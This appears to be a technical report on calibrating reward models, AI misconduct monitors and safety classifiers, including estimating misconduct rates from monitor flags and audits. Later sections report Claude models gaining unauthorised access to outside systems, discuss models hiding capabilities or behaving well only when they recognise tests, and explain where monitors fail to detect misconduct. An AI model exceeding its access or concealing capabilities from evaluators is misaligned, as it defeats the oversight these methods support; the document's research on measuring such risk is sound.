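If the rewards for one prompt all rise by 5, the right threshold for stopping generation rises by 5 too. Suppose a developer stops generating answers to any prompt once one reaches a reward of 3. On a prompt whose answers score between 4 and 6, generation stops at the first answer, even if it is the worst the model could give. On a prompt whose answers score between −2 and 1, generation never stops. Kalayci and colleagues found large differences in the median reward across 100 prompts scored by the same reward model.

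The method estimates each prompt's 99th-percentile reward and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to measure how close an answer comes to it. On two collections of prompts, it matched the reward of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer answers. Matching reward is little evidence that the answers were equally good by any other standard.

*BEACON* (2025) describes a similar rule that subtracts the prompt's average reward and divides by the spread before comparing an answer with a threshold. This removes the offset, but the scale of the rewards still affects the decision because the rule also divides the penalty for generating another answer by the spread. If a reward model exaggerated the gaps between answers, the rule would keep generating answers for longer.

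A threshold set relative to the answers to the same prompt can't show whether any of them is acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators reject all the answers, so a score above zero means that an answer is good enough. The threshold must still rise with the number of answers, n, because each extra answer is another chance for an unacceptable one to score above zero, just as each extra check is another chance for a monitor to raise a false alarm.

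### Sharing out computation across questions

A developer with many questions might want to spend more attempts on the hard ones, which requires an estimate of how hard each question is. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use process reward models, which score a solution while it is still in progress. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

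n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For a 99% chance of success, a question with p = 0.9 needs 2 attempts, and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. If the score for the harder question is also 0.9, the developer makes only 2 attempts, and the chance of a correct answer among them is 19%.

Researchers measured the error in scores from one of the best small open process reward models. They had six language models start solving problems, continued each partial solution many times, and compared how often it led to a correct answer with the score the reward model gave it. The problems came from MATH500, which resembles the reward model's training data, and from two years of the AIME, a competition with much harder problems.

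The scores were too high, and nearly all of the squared error on the AIME came from overestimates. On MATH500, the calibration error was 28% for Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of the six models, and 10% for Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest at solving a problem in one attempt. Qwen-2.5-7B's error rose to 35% on the AIME, where the link between weaker models and larger errors is less clear. R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most AIME problems in one attempt, had the largest error, 51%, and Llama-3.2-1B had the smallest, 24%. When all score bins are weighted equally, R1-Qwen-7B has a smaller error than Llama-3.2-1B.

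Process reward models are bound to misstate some models' chance of success, because their input doesn't identify the model that will finish the solution. When the number of attempts was set, the reward model received only the question, so its scores led to the same average number for all six models. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with at most 64 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | 64 attempts | Budget from original scores | Budget from calibrated scores |
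|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% |

The original scores allowed barely more than one attempt per question, which eliminated the benefit of best-of-n. The calibrated scores kept most of that benefit while using 23–64% of the full budget. The original scores picked the final answer in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the number of attempts. Part of that difference reflects caution, because the calibrated budget used a deliberately low estimate of p that the true value should exceed about 90% of the time.

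Even with accurate levels, giving the hardest questions the most attempts can be wasteful. If a question already has k attempts, one more raises its overall chance of being solved by p(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With k = 5, that is 6.6 percentage points for a question with p = 0.2, about 1 point for p = 0.01 and almost nothing for p = 0.9. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) finds that questions of middling difficulty should get the most attempts. The rule from Park, Greenewald and colleagues achieved 50–100% of the possible gain over an equal split when the model solved most of the questions, but giving harder questions more attempts achieved almost none of that gain when the model failed most of them.

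Later methods also estimate how uncertain p is. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a distribution for p to set the number of attempts. The reward model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) predicts both p and how reliable that prediction is. This method reduced the amount of text generated by up to a third while improving accuracy.

### Adding several rewards

Developers often want answers that are good in more than one way, and the simplest way to combine the rewards is to add them. Suppose one answer gets 6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and another gets 5 and 0.9. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and safety from 0 to 1, the first answer wins by 6.1 to 5.9, even though it is only slightly more helpful and far less safe. Dividing helpfulness by ten reverses the result, 0.7 to 1.4. Both reward models rank the answers correctly in either case. Adding a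 constant to either reward would not change which answer wins, because every answer to the prompt would get the same increase, but the scale of each reward acts as its weight in the total.

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses differences of scale between the rewards used to train image generators. It replaces each reward with the average Bradley–Terry probability that the image beats others made from the same prompt, which puts all the rewards between 0 and 1. Some differences of scale remain, because a reward model with exaggerated gaps between its scores will give probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and so still have more influence.

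Goals can also conflict regardless of how their scores are scaled. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to train an image generator on an aesthetic reward alone, its images beat the original model's in 82% of comparisons on aesthetics but only 46% on matching the prompt. So when they trained on several rewards, they chose their preferred examples from images that no other image beat on every reward, instead of relying on a weighted sum.

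### Training with a penalty for change

In training, the reward affects how likely the model is to give each answer. A developer usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π gives the probability of each answer from the trained model, π_ref gives the same for the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, define

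π* = π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The best trained model is therefore π*, which is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β).

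Suppose two answers are equally likely before training, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e, so its probability rises from 50% to 73%. Adding 100 to both rewards multiplies both terms by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z, so the probability is still 73%. Tripling both rewards multiplies the odds by e³ instead, which raises the probability to 95%.

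The 73% is also the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of 1. In this special case, a reward model with calibrated preferences produces a model that gives each answer as often as people prefer it, while exaggerated gaps produce a model that almost always gives the favoured answer. Exaggeration can also make a ranking error more damaging. If the reward model has the order wrong, the trained model gives the worse answer 95% of the time instead of 73%.

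With more than two answers, the curvature of the reward also matters. The table shows the result for three answers that start out equally likely, with β = 1, and every row ranks the answers in the same order.

| Rewards | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Plus 10: 10, 11, 12 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Tripled: 0, 3, 6 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% |
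| Squared: 0, 1, 4 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |
| Square root: 0, 1, 1.41 | 12.8% | 34.7% | 52.5% |

Tripling β would exactly undo the tripled rewards, because only r/β matters. No single β can undo the squaring or correct for a scale that differs between prompts.

Developers can also choose the curvature to suit how people will use the model. Balashankar and colleagues do this by reshaping each answer's rank u, which lies between 0 and 1. If users will keep the best of four answers, training on e^(10u) rewards the top ranks most. If an attacker will try several times and keep the most harmful answer, training on −e^(−10u) penalises the bottom ranks most. Models trained this way beat the starting model in a larger share of comparisons than the best other method did, by up to 3–8% depending on the task. A larger model judged these comparisons, and it agreed with human preferences only about 77%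 of the time.

### Normalising rewards within each prompt

Many training methods adjust the rewards for each prompt before using them. Three common adjustments remove different things.

| Adjustment within a prompt | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average reward | Offset | Scale, curvature, order |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | Offset, scale | Curvature, order |
| Replace each reward with its rank | Offset, scale, curvature | Order |

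Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can remove information about how much better one answer is than another. Two answers with rewards 0 and 0.1 become −1 and 1, and so do two answers with rewards 0 and 10. With β = 1, the probability of the higher-reward answer rises from 50% to 88% in both cases, although the smaller difference may be noise. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, and some training methods drop prompts that the model always solves or never solves.

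To see how much reward models vary between prompts, Balashankar and colleagues took ten prompts from a collection of requests for help, sampled 100 answers to each and plotted every answer's reward against its rank. On most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, by distances that differed between prompts. The same difference in rank would therefore push training harder on some prompts than on others, though this isn't a fault in the reward model itself, since nobody had trained it to output ranks. Ten prompts and one reward model are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

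Ranks avoid this difference, and strictly increasing changes to the reward model do not affect them. They have to be estimated from samples, and with 100 sampled answers, all the ranks for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values with at least 95% probability. In one comparison, training on ranks from answers sampled in advance worked about as well as GRPO, a widely used method that normalises rewards over answers sampled during training.

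None of these adjustments corrects a wrong ranking. They also can't supply the level of risk if the scores don't capture it, so the best of ten dangerous answers gets the same normalised reward as the best of ten harmless ones.

### Training on absolute judgements

Labels on single answers can supply the level of quality that comparisons between answers lack. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. Comparisons train the model to rate the preferred answer higher, and labels of "bad", "normal" or "good" tie an answer's rating to the bottom, middle or top third of the scale. The model was tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs.

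| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, without this training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained on comparisons and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The baseline is a general-purpose language model, so the table doesn't show that the new method is better calibrated than the usual Bradley–Terry reward model. Much of the improvement in calibration may also come from more accurate judgements. If an overconfident model's accuracy rises by 21 points while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error falls by about 21 points, almost exactly the fall from the first row to the last. This comparison is rough, because the calibration error used the three quality tiers and the accuracy may not have. Better evidence that the level of the scores is meaningful comes from 200 answers that experts had picked as clearly good or clearly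 bad. The final model mostly rated the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took their labels from real users instead. They had a language model read WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer. This produced 186,000 examples on a four-point scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward is the expected rating, so it has the same meaning for every prompt. However, about 82% of follow-up messages in an initial sample expressed no clear view, and Peng and colleagues left out the examples that stayed neutral. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore describe only the users who react, who may differ from the rest.

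A few labels can shift the level of reward for a whole class of answers. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels to account for this. Without the corrections, the smaller of their two models gave the higher reward to a proper refusal in only 28.5% of test pairs, down from 90.4% with them, while its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. Both changes are consistent with the model having learned to give all refusals lower rewards.

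WildReward's preferences were well calibrated, with a calibration error of 2.8% compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. Peng and colleagues had first used half of the test pairs to fit a curve from reward gaps to confidence, so these figures don't show how accurate the raw gaps were. They also don't measure offsets, because each pair came from a single prompt.

A separate test compared answers across prompts by measuring the AUROC over a pooled set of 948 conversations with positive or negative feedback. If a reward model adds a different offset to the scores for each prompt, some bad answers will outscore good answers to other prompts, and the AUROC will fall. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on pairs, but it had an advantage because the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data and were labeled in almost the same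 way.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts. They generated eight answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM supplied the rewards. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number would not have changed which two answers were selected, so the gain over ArmoRM came from better ranking of the answers to each prompt, not from the shared scale.

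## Estimating how often misconduct occurs

A developer can pick the best of eight answers without knowing how good any of them is. But a claim such as "fewer than one task in a thousand involves misconduct" concerns only the level of risk, which is how many tasks are harmful rather than which ones.

Good ranking alone isn't enough to estimate how often misconduct occurs. Every collection of transcripts has a most suspicious tenth, even if no transcript is harmful. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a monitor can have an AUROC of 0.935 whether 1% or 0.01% of transcripts are harmful.

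### Averaging and counting scores

If scores were probabilities, adding them up would give the expected number of harmful transcripts. For Monitor A the sum is 200 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.5 + 9,000 × 0.1 = 1,480, but only 100 transcripts are harmful. Counting the transcripts that score 0.5 or more gives 1,000, of which 908 are harmless.

| Estimate from Monitor A | Harmful transcripts implied |
|---|---|
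| Sum of the scores | 1,480 |
| Sum of the squared scores | 452 |
| Sum of the scores raised to the 30th power | 8 |
| Number of scores of 0.5 or more | 1,000 |
| True number | 100 |

The first three rows rank the transcripts identically. A company that chose the 30th power could report a rate below one in a thousand, and the monitor's AUROC would be no evidence against that rate.

Monitor B ranks transcripts poorly, but its scores add up to exactly 100. That sum is right only while the base rate stays at 1%. Suppose 300 transcripts are harmful one month, and both monitors score harmful and harmless transcripts as before. B's scores would then add up to 102. Even A's recalibrated scores would add up to only 137, because they were calibrated to the old base rate. Averaging calibrated scores can therefore miss most of a rise in misconduct.

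### Subtracting the expected false alarms

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978. Let p be the share of transcripts that the monitor flags, H its detection rate, F its false-alarm rate and ō the base rate. Flags come from harmful and harmless transcripts, so

p = Hō + F(1 − ō)

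Subtracting F from both sides gives p − F = (H − F)ō, and therefore

ō = (p − F) / (H − F)

The formula works only if H and F differ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states. A monitor that flags harmful and harmless transcripts at the same rate can't show how many of each there are.

If Monitor A flags every score of 0.5 or more, it flags 10% of transcripts, with a detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 9.17%. The estimated share of harmful transcripts is (0.10 − 0.0917) / (0.92 − 0.0917) = 0.010, or 1%, which is correct. In the month with 300 harmful transcripts, Monitor A would flag 11.7% and the formula would give 3%, also correct. This method works even if the scores aren't probabilities, but the company needs to know the false-alarm rate very precisely.

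| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4% |
| 9.17% (true) | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0% |
| 11% | −1.2% |

An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, which is more than the true rate. Errors in the detection rate matter much less. If the company believed that A caught 80% of harmful transcripts instead of 92%, it would estimate a base rate of 1.2%. An estimate of zero may mean only that the company slightly overestimated the false-alarm rate.

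The false-alarm rate must also be measured on the same kind of traffic it will be applied to. At the same threshold, the cyber-misuse probe built by Alfano and colleagues flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions but 6.9% of harmless transcripts from deployment. A company that measured the rate on the coding sessions and applied it to the deployment transcripts would conclude that more than 6% of those transcripts contained misuse, even if none did.

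### Rates measured by language-model judges

Researchers often use a language model as a judge and report the share of answers it approves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to this share. In the paper's example, a judge wrongly approves 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. These errors cancel when 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of answers are correct. The raw approval rate overstates the true share of correct answers when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is higher. For Monitor A, the errors cancel at a misconduct rate of 53%, so the share of cases it flags overstates any rate of misconduct that a company is likely to encounter.

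To estimate a judge's error rates, people label a sample of the cases it has judged. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this sample in their confidence interval. With the symbols above, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − ō)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + ō² H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²

Here n is the number of unlabelled cases, m₀ the number of labelled negatives (harmless transcripts, for a monitor) and m₁ the number of labelled positives (harmful transcripts). When misconduct is rare, ō² is tiny and the third term almost disappears. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten cases of each type, and then labelling mostly the type that contributes more uncertainty. For rare misconduct this is nearly always the harmless type, which is also easier to find.

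In one of their examples, the judge approves 30% of answers, and about 200 labelled answers are enough to make the confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. With its error rates, this judge would approve 30% of answers even if none were correct, so the corrected estimate is zero. The interval reaches almost to 10%, which is far too wide for a claim about a rate of one in a thousand. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so making it a hundred times narrower would take about two million labels.

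A monitor that separates cases better needs fewer labels. The next table uses the variance formula to show how many labelled harmless transcripts Monitors A and B each need to estimate a 1% base rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. It assumes unlimited traffic and a known detection rate.

| What the monitor flags | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Labelled harmless transcripts needed |
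|---|---|---|---|
| A, scores of 0.5 or more | 92% | 9.2% | 18,300 |
| A, scores of 0.9 | 60% | 1.4% | 6,100 |
| B, scores of 0.03 | 60% | 19.6% | 145,000 |

Ranking cases well can't produce an estimate by itself, but it greatly reduces the number of labels needed for the correction. A's stricter threshold needs only a third as many labels as its looser one, even though it misses more harmful transcripts, because low false-alarm rates are easier to estimate precisely. B's detection rate is closer to its false-alarm rate, and the correction divides by the difference between the two, so the estimate is unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about LLM judges.

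That paper also describes another method, PPI++, which starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample:

estimate = rate in sample + λ × (share flagged in new cases − share flagged in sample)

If the judge flags new cases more often than those in the sample, the estimate rises. The multiplier λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If a developer used recalibrated scores instead of flags and had unlimited traffic, the adjustment would reduce the variance by RES divided by UNC, which is 18% for Monitor A and 1% for Monitor B. Most of the precision would still come from the human labels.

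Lee and colleagues show that PPI-style methods can become biased when the labelled cases and the new ones come from different distributions, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased if the judge's two error rates stay the same. A developer who labels one model's transcripts and reuses the error rates for its successor assumes that they haven't changed. If the judge wrongly flags a larger share of the new model's harmless transcripts, the developer will mistake the extra flags for a rise in misconduct.

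### Random audits in every score band

A company can avoid relying on old error rates by having people read a random sample of current transcripts. Reading only the highest-scoring transcripts sets a lower limit on the rate of misconduct, but showing that misconduct is rare requires an upper limit. If reviewers read everything that A scored 0.5 or more, they find 92 harmful transcripts and know that the rate is at least 0.92%, but they learn nothing about the other 9,000. If A gave its lowest score to every case of some unfamiliar kind of misconduct, those 9,000 could include 8 harmful transcripts or 800, and reviewers would find the same 92 either way.

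To correct this, the company can audit a random sample from every score band, multiply the harm rate in each sample by the number of transcripts in that band, and add up the results. With 1,000 audits, it might read all 200 transcripts in A's top band, 300 from the middle and 500 from the bottom.

| Score | Transcripts | Audited | Harmful in a typical sample | Estimated harmful in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
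| 0.9 | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 300 | 12 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 500 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 18 |

The total is 92 or 110, close to the true 100. This plan has a standard error of about 14 transcripts, compared with about 30 for 1,000 audits drawn at random from the whole collection. Its error is lower because the monitor's ranking shows where harm is concentrated. If the ranking were bad, the estimate would still be unbiased but less precise.

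The lowest band still gets half of the audits because it contains 90% of the transcripts. There is a 63% chance that these 500 audits will find no harmful transcripts. If they find none, the company should not report a harm rate of zero, because a clean sample of 500 rules out only rates above 0.6% with 95% confidence. As many as 54 harmful transcripts could remain in the band.

### How many clean audits a low bound needs

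The calculation that gave the number of harmless cases needed to set a threshold also gives the number of audits needed to put an upper limit on the rate of misconduct. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a company needs 299 random audits that find no misconduct. To claim that it is below 0.1%, the company needs 2,995, or 4,742 if one of the audited transcripts is harmful.

Even a company whose claim is true will often fail to establish it this way. If the rate is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, the chance that 2,995 audits are all clean is 22%. If the rate is 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

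Auditors also miss some harmful transcripts. If they recognise only 60% of those they read, 2,995 clean audits show only that the rate is below 0.17%, and the company needs about 5,000 to bring that limit back to 0.1%. The limit doesn't cover misconduct that auditors can't recognise at all, however many transcripts they read.

Random audits become impractical for very rare events. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic had missed when assembling the 141,000, so even a perfect monitor applied to those would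 not have found it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this is a lower limit because it counts only detected cases. The second stage covered 2% of the transcripts, so the conclusion depends on how often the first stage missed an incident. The first stage caught all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence, since at 95% confidence it rules out only detection rates below 47%. It is sensible for the first stage to look for connections to outside systems, because a model can't break into one without a connection. Random audits could hardly replace that reasoning,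 because showing that fewer than one in ten million of the unflagged transcripts contained an incident would require reading 30 million of them and finding none.

### Judging a claim that risk is low

A company may also want to claim that the risk of a catastrophe is low when none has happened. It then has no harm rate to measure, so the claim has to rest on an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its eight main claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The company rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

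METR's staff assessed this argument in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had proved effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

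Their doubt about detection concerns the same quantity as H in the Rogan–Gladen formula. Suppose a company believes there is a 20% chance that its risk is high. Its assessment always gives "low" when the risk is low, but also gives "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 17%. The result may well be correct, but nearly all the company's confidence in it comes from what it believed before the assessment.

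Limited capability is evidence of low risk that doesn't depend on counting misconduct. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, the risk is low however often it might try. This reasoning weakens as models improve, and it fails if models can hide their capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own assessment, that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misconduct will be too low, and more tests of the same kind won't correct it.

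In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether AI systems, as they become more powerful, would try to weaken human control or take over completely. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

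## Correcting the level after the fact

If a company can label some of the cases its tool has scored, it can correct the level of the scores without retraining the tool. It compares the scores with the labels, finds a rule that turns each score into a better estimate of risk, and applies the rule to new cases.

### Five corrections to one set of scores

Suppose a safety classifier has scored 500 requests, 100 at each of five scores, and people have labelled them all. Sixty are harmful, a base rate of 12%, but the average score is 0.5. The table shows how five methods adjust each score.

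| Score | Harmful, of 100 | Observed rate | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | 35% | 34% | 66% | 35% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 14% | 14% | 56% | 14% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4% | 7% | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 6% | 4% | 44% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 34% | 1% | 5% |

The simplest method replaces each score with the harm rate observed at that score. This fits the 500 requests perfectly, but it gives requests scored 0.3 a higher estimated risk than those scored 0.5 because of two extra harmful requests, which could easily be chance. Siegert mentions logistic regression as a way to avoid such overfitting.

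Platt scaling is logistic regression on the tool's own output. It works with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The slope a and intercept b, here 0.87 and −2.56, are the values that give the best logarithmic score on the labelled cases. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, which become −0.65, or a risk of 34%. Correcting simple overconfidence changes only the slope, and the base-rate correction in odds changes only the intercept. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged. Because it fits the same two numbers to all 500 requests, it also smooths over the dip at 0.5 that arose by chance, but it can't fit a curve of a very different shape.

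Temperature scaling is a one-parameter version of Platt scaling that divides the log-odds by a number T, the temperature, and has no intercept. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found it surprisingly effective for image and document classifiers. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it doesn't change, and every other score stays on the same side of 0.5. Temperature scaling of a two-way classifier therefore never changes a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, and it can't correct a base rate by itself. In the example, the best T is 3.3, which moves 0.9 towards the true rate but moves 0.1 to 0.34, further from the true rate. The average stated risk remains 50%.

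For Monitor A, the best temperature is 0.53, which raises the top score from 0.9 to 0.98 even though only 30% of the transcripts with that score are harmful. Monitor A's many correct "safe" verdicts make it look underconfident, so the fit moves its scores closer to 0 and 1.

Isotonic regression is the merging procedure behind the CORP diagrams. It never reverses the order of two scores, but it can tie them, as it does here by pooling 0.3 and 0.5 at 5%. This tie removes a reversal in the labelled requests, which raises the AUROC on them slightly, from 0.788 to 0.792. If requests scored 0.5 really are riskier than those scored 0.3, the tie loses information about new requests. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that for a tool with only a few distinct scores, the result is just a lookup table. Neither isotonic regression nor temperature scaling guarantees any particular false-alarm rate.

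Contextual calibration needs no labelled cases. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced it to correct a language model's bias towards particular answers. The developer gives the model an input without content, such as "N/A" or a single space, and treats any departure from an even split between the labels as bias. With two labels, the correction divides every case's odds by the odds for the blank input. If the blank input scores 0.7, its odds are 7/3, so a case that scored 0.9 has its odds reduced from 9 to about 3.9, which gives a score of 0.79. This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of about −0.85. It keeps the cases in the same order but can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. The correction doesn't take into account how often requests are harmful. It also assumes that a blank input should score 0.5, which is odd for a safety classifier because a blank request is safe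 and should get a low score.

### Tests on safety classifiers

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and contextual calibration on the nine classifiers in their survey. They fitted each temperature on XSTest alone and used it on every benchmark, because most of the benchmarks had no separate data for fitting. For contextual calibration, they used a single space as the blank input. The table gives average calibration errors for confidence in the verdict.

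| Classifier | Requests: before | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: before | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
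| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling reduced the error on responses for eight of the nine classifiers, but by no more than about 3 percentage points. Every classifier's average error remained at 14% or higher. A temperature fitted on each benchmark's own data might have reduced the error more.

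Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works well for requests, where it lowered the average error of five of the six classifiers. But two of the seven request benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a correction that makes a classifier flag everything gets a low error on them. WildGuard rated the blank request 99.5% likely to be safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of harm it gave each request by about 200, turning a score of 1% into 67%. WildGuard's calibration error fell to 0.2% or less on the two harmful-only benchmarks and rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. On the five benchmarks that include both safe and harmful requests, contextual calibration lowered the average error of only two classifiers, the original Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive.

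Correcting for the bias measured on a blank input made seven of the nine classifiers worse on responses, perhaps because a blank response to a blank request is not neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar failure when a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the model is biased towards yes, apparently because the two texts match. The paper instead estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabelled cases. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the average error on requests rose for all six classifiers. The method treats a high average score as bias, even when most of the batch really is harmful.

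Better training may work as well as correcting the scores afterwards. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be robust to paraphrasing. Without correction, these models were calibrated at least as well as the original models were after temperature scaling.

### The case for treating a wrong level as a minor fault

Recalibration can remove the reliability term using some labelled cases, but no remapping of the scores can raise the resolution term. It seems to follow that a company should choose the tool that separates cases best and correct the level of its scores afterwards. Dimitriadis and colleagues make much the same argument about solar flare forecasts, saying that recalibration can address Trinity College Dublin's overstated risks but that the Korean agency's lack of discrimination "cannot be remedied". Monitors A and B fit this argument too.

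*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested a gate that decides which inputs a simple model can safely handle in place of a more complex one. Averaged over 35 datasets, temperature scaling cut the gate's calibration error from 18% to 7% in one setting, but the share of inputs the simple model could take over fell from 45% to 42%. The paper concludes that a substantial improvement would need "a stronger gate, not better calibration". Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, matched the distribution of language-model judges' scores to that of human ratings on a small labelled set. They found that corrections of this general kind narrowed the gap in error between small and large judges, which suggests that part of the small judges' disadvantage lay in the level of their scores rather than in their ranking. Matching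 the human distribution is a weak test by itself, however, because a judge that scored at random could do it perfectly.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give the related principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Suppose each day's outcome varies around a daily mean with a variance of 1, and the daily means themselves vary with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows the day's mean can issue a distribution with a variance of 1. One who knows only the long-run record issues the same distribution every day, with a variance of 2. Both pass the standard check of calibration, but the first is better under the principle because its forecasts are more concentrated. Gneiting and colleagues only conjecture, in deliberately loose terms, that following the principle leads to ideal forecasts. For yes-or-no events, Dimitriadis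 and colleagues prove that the sharper of two calibrated forecasts is better for every user.

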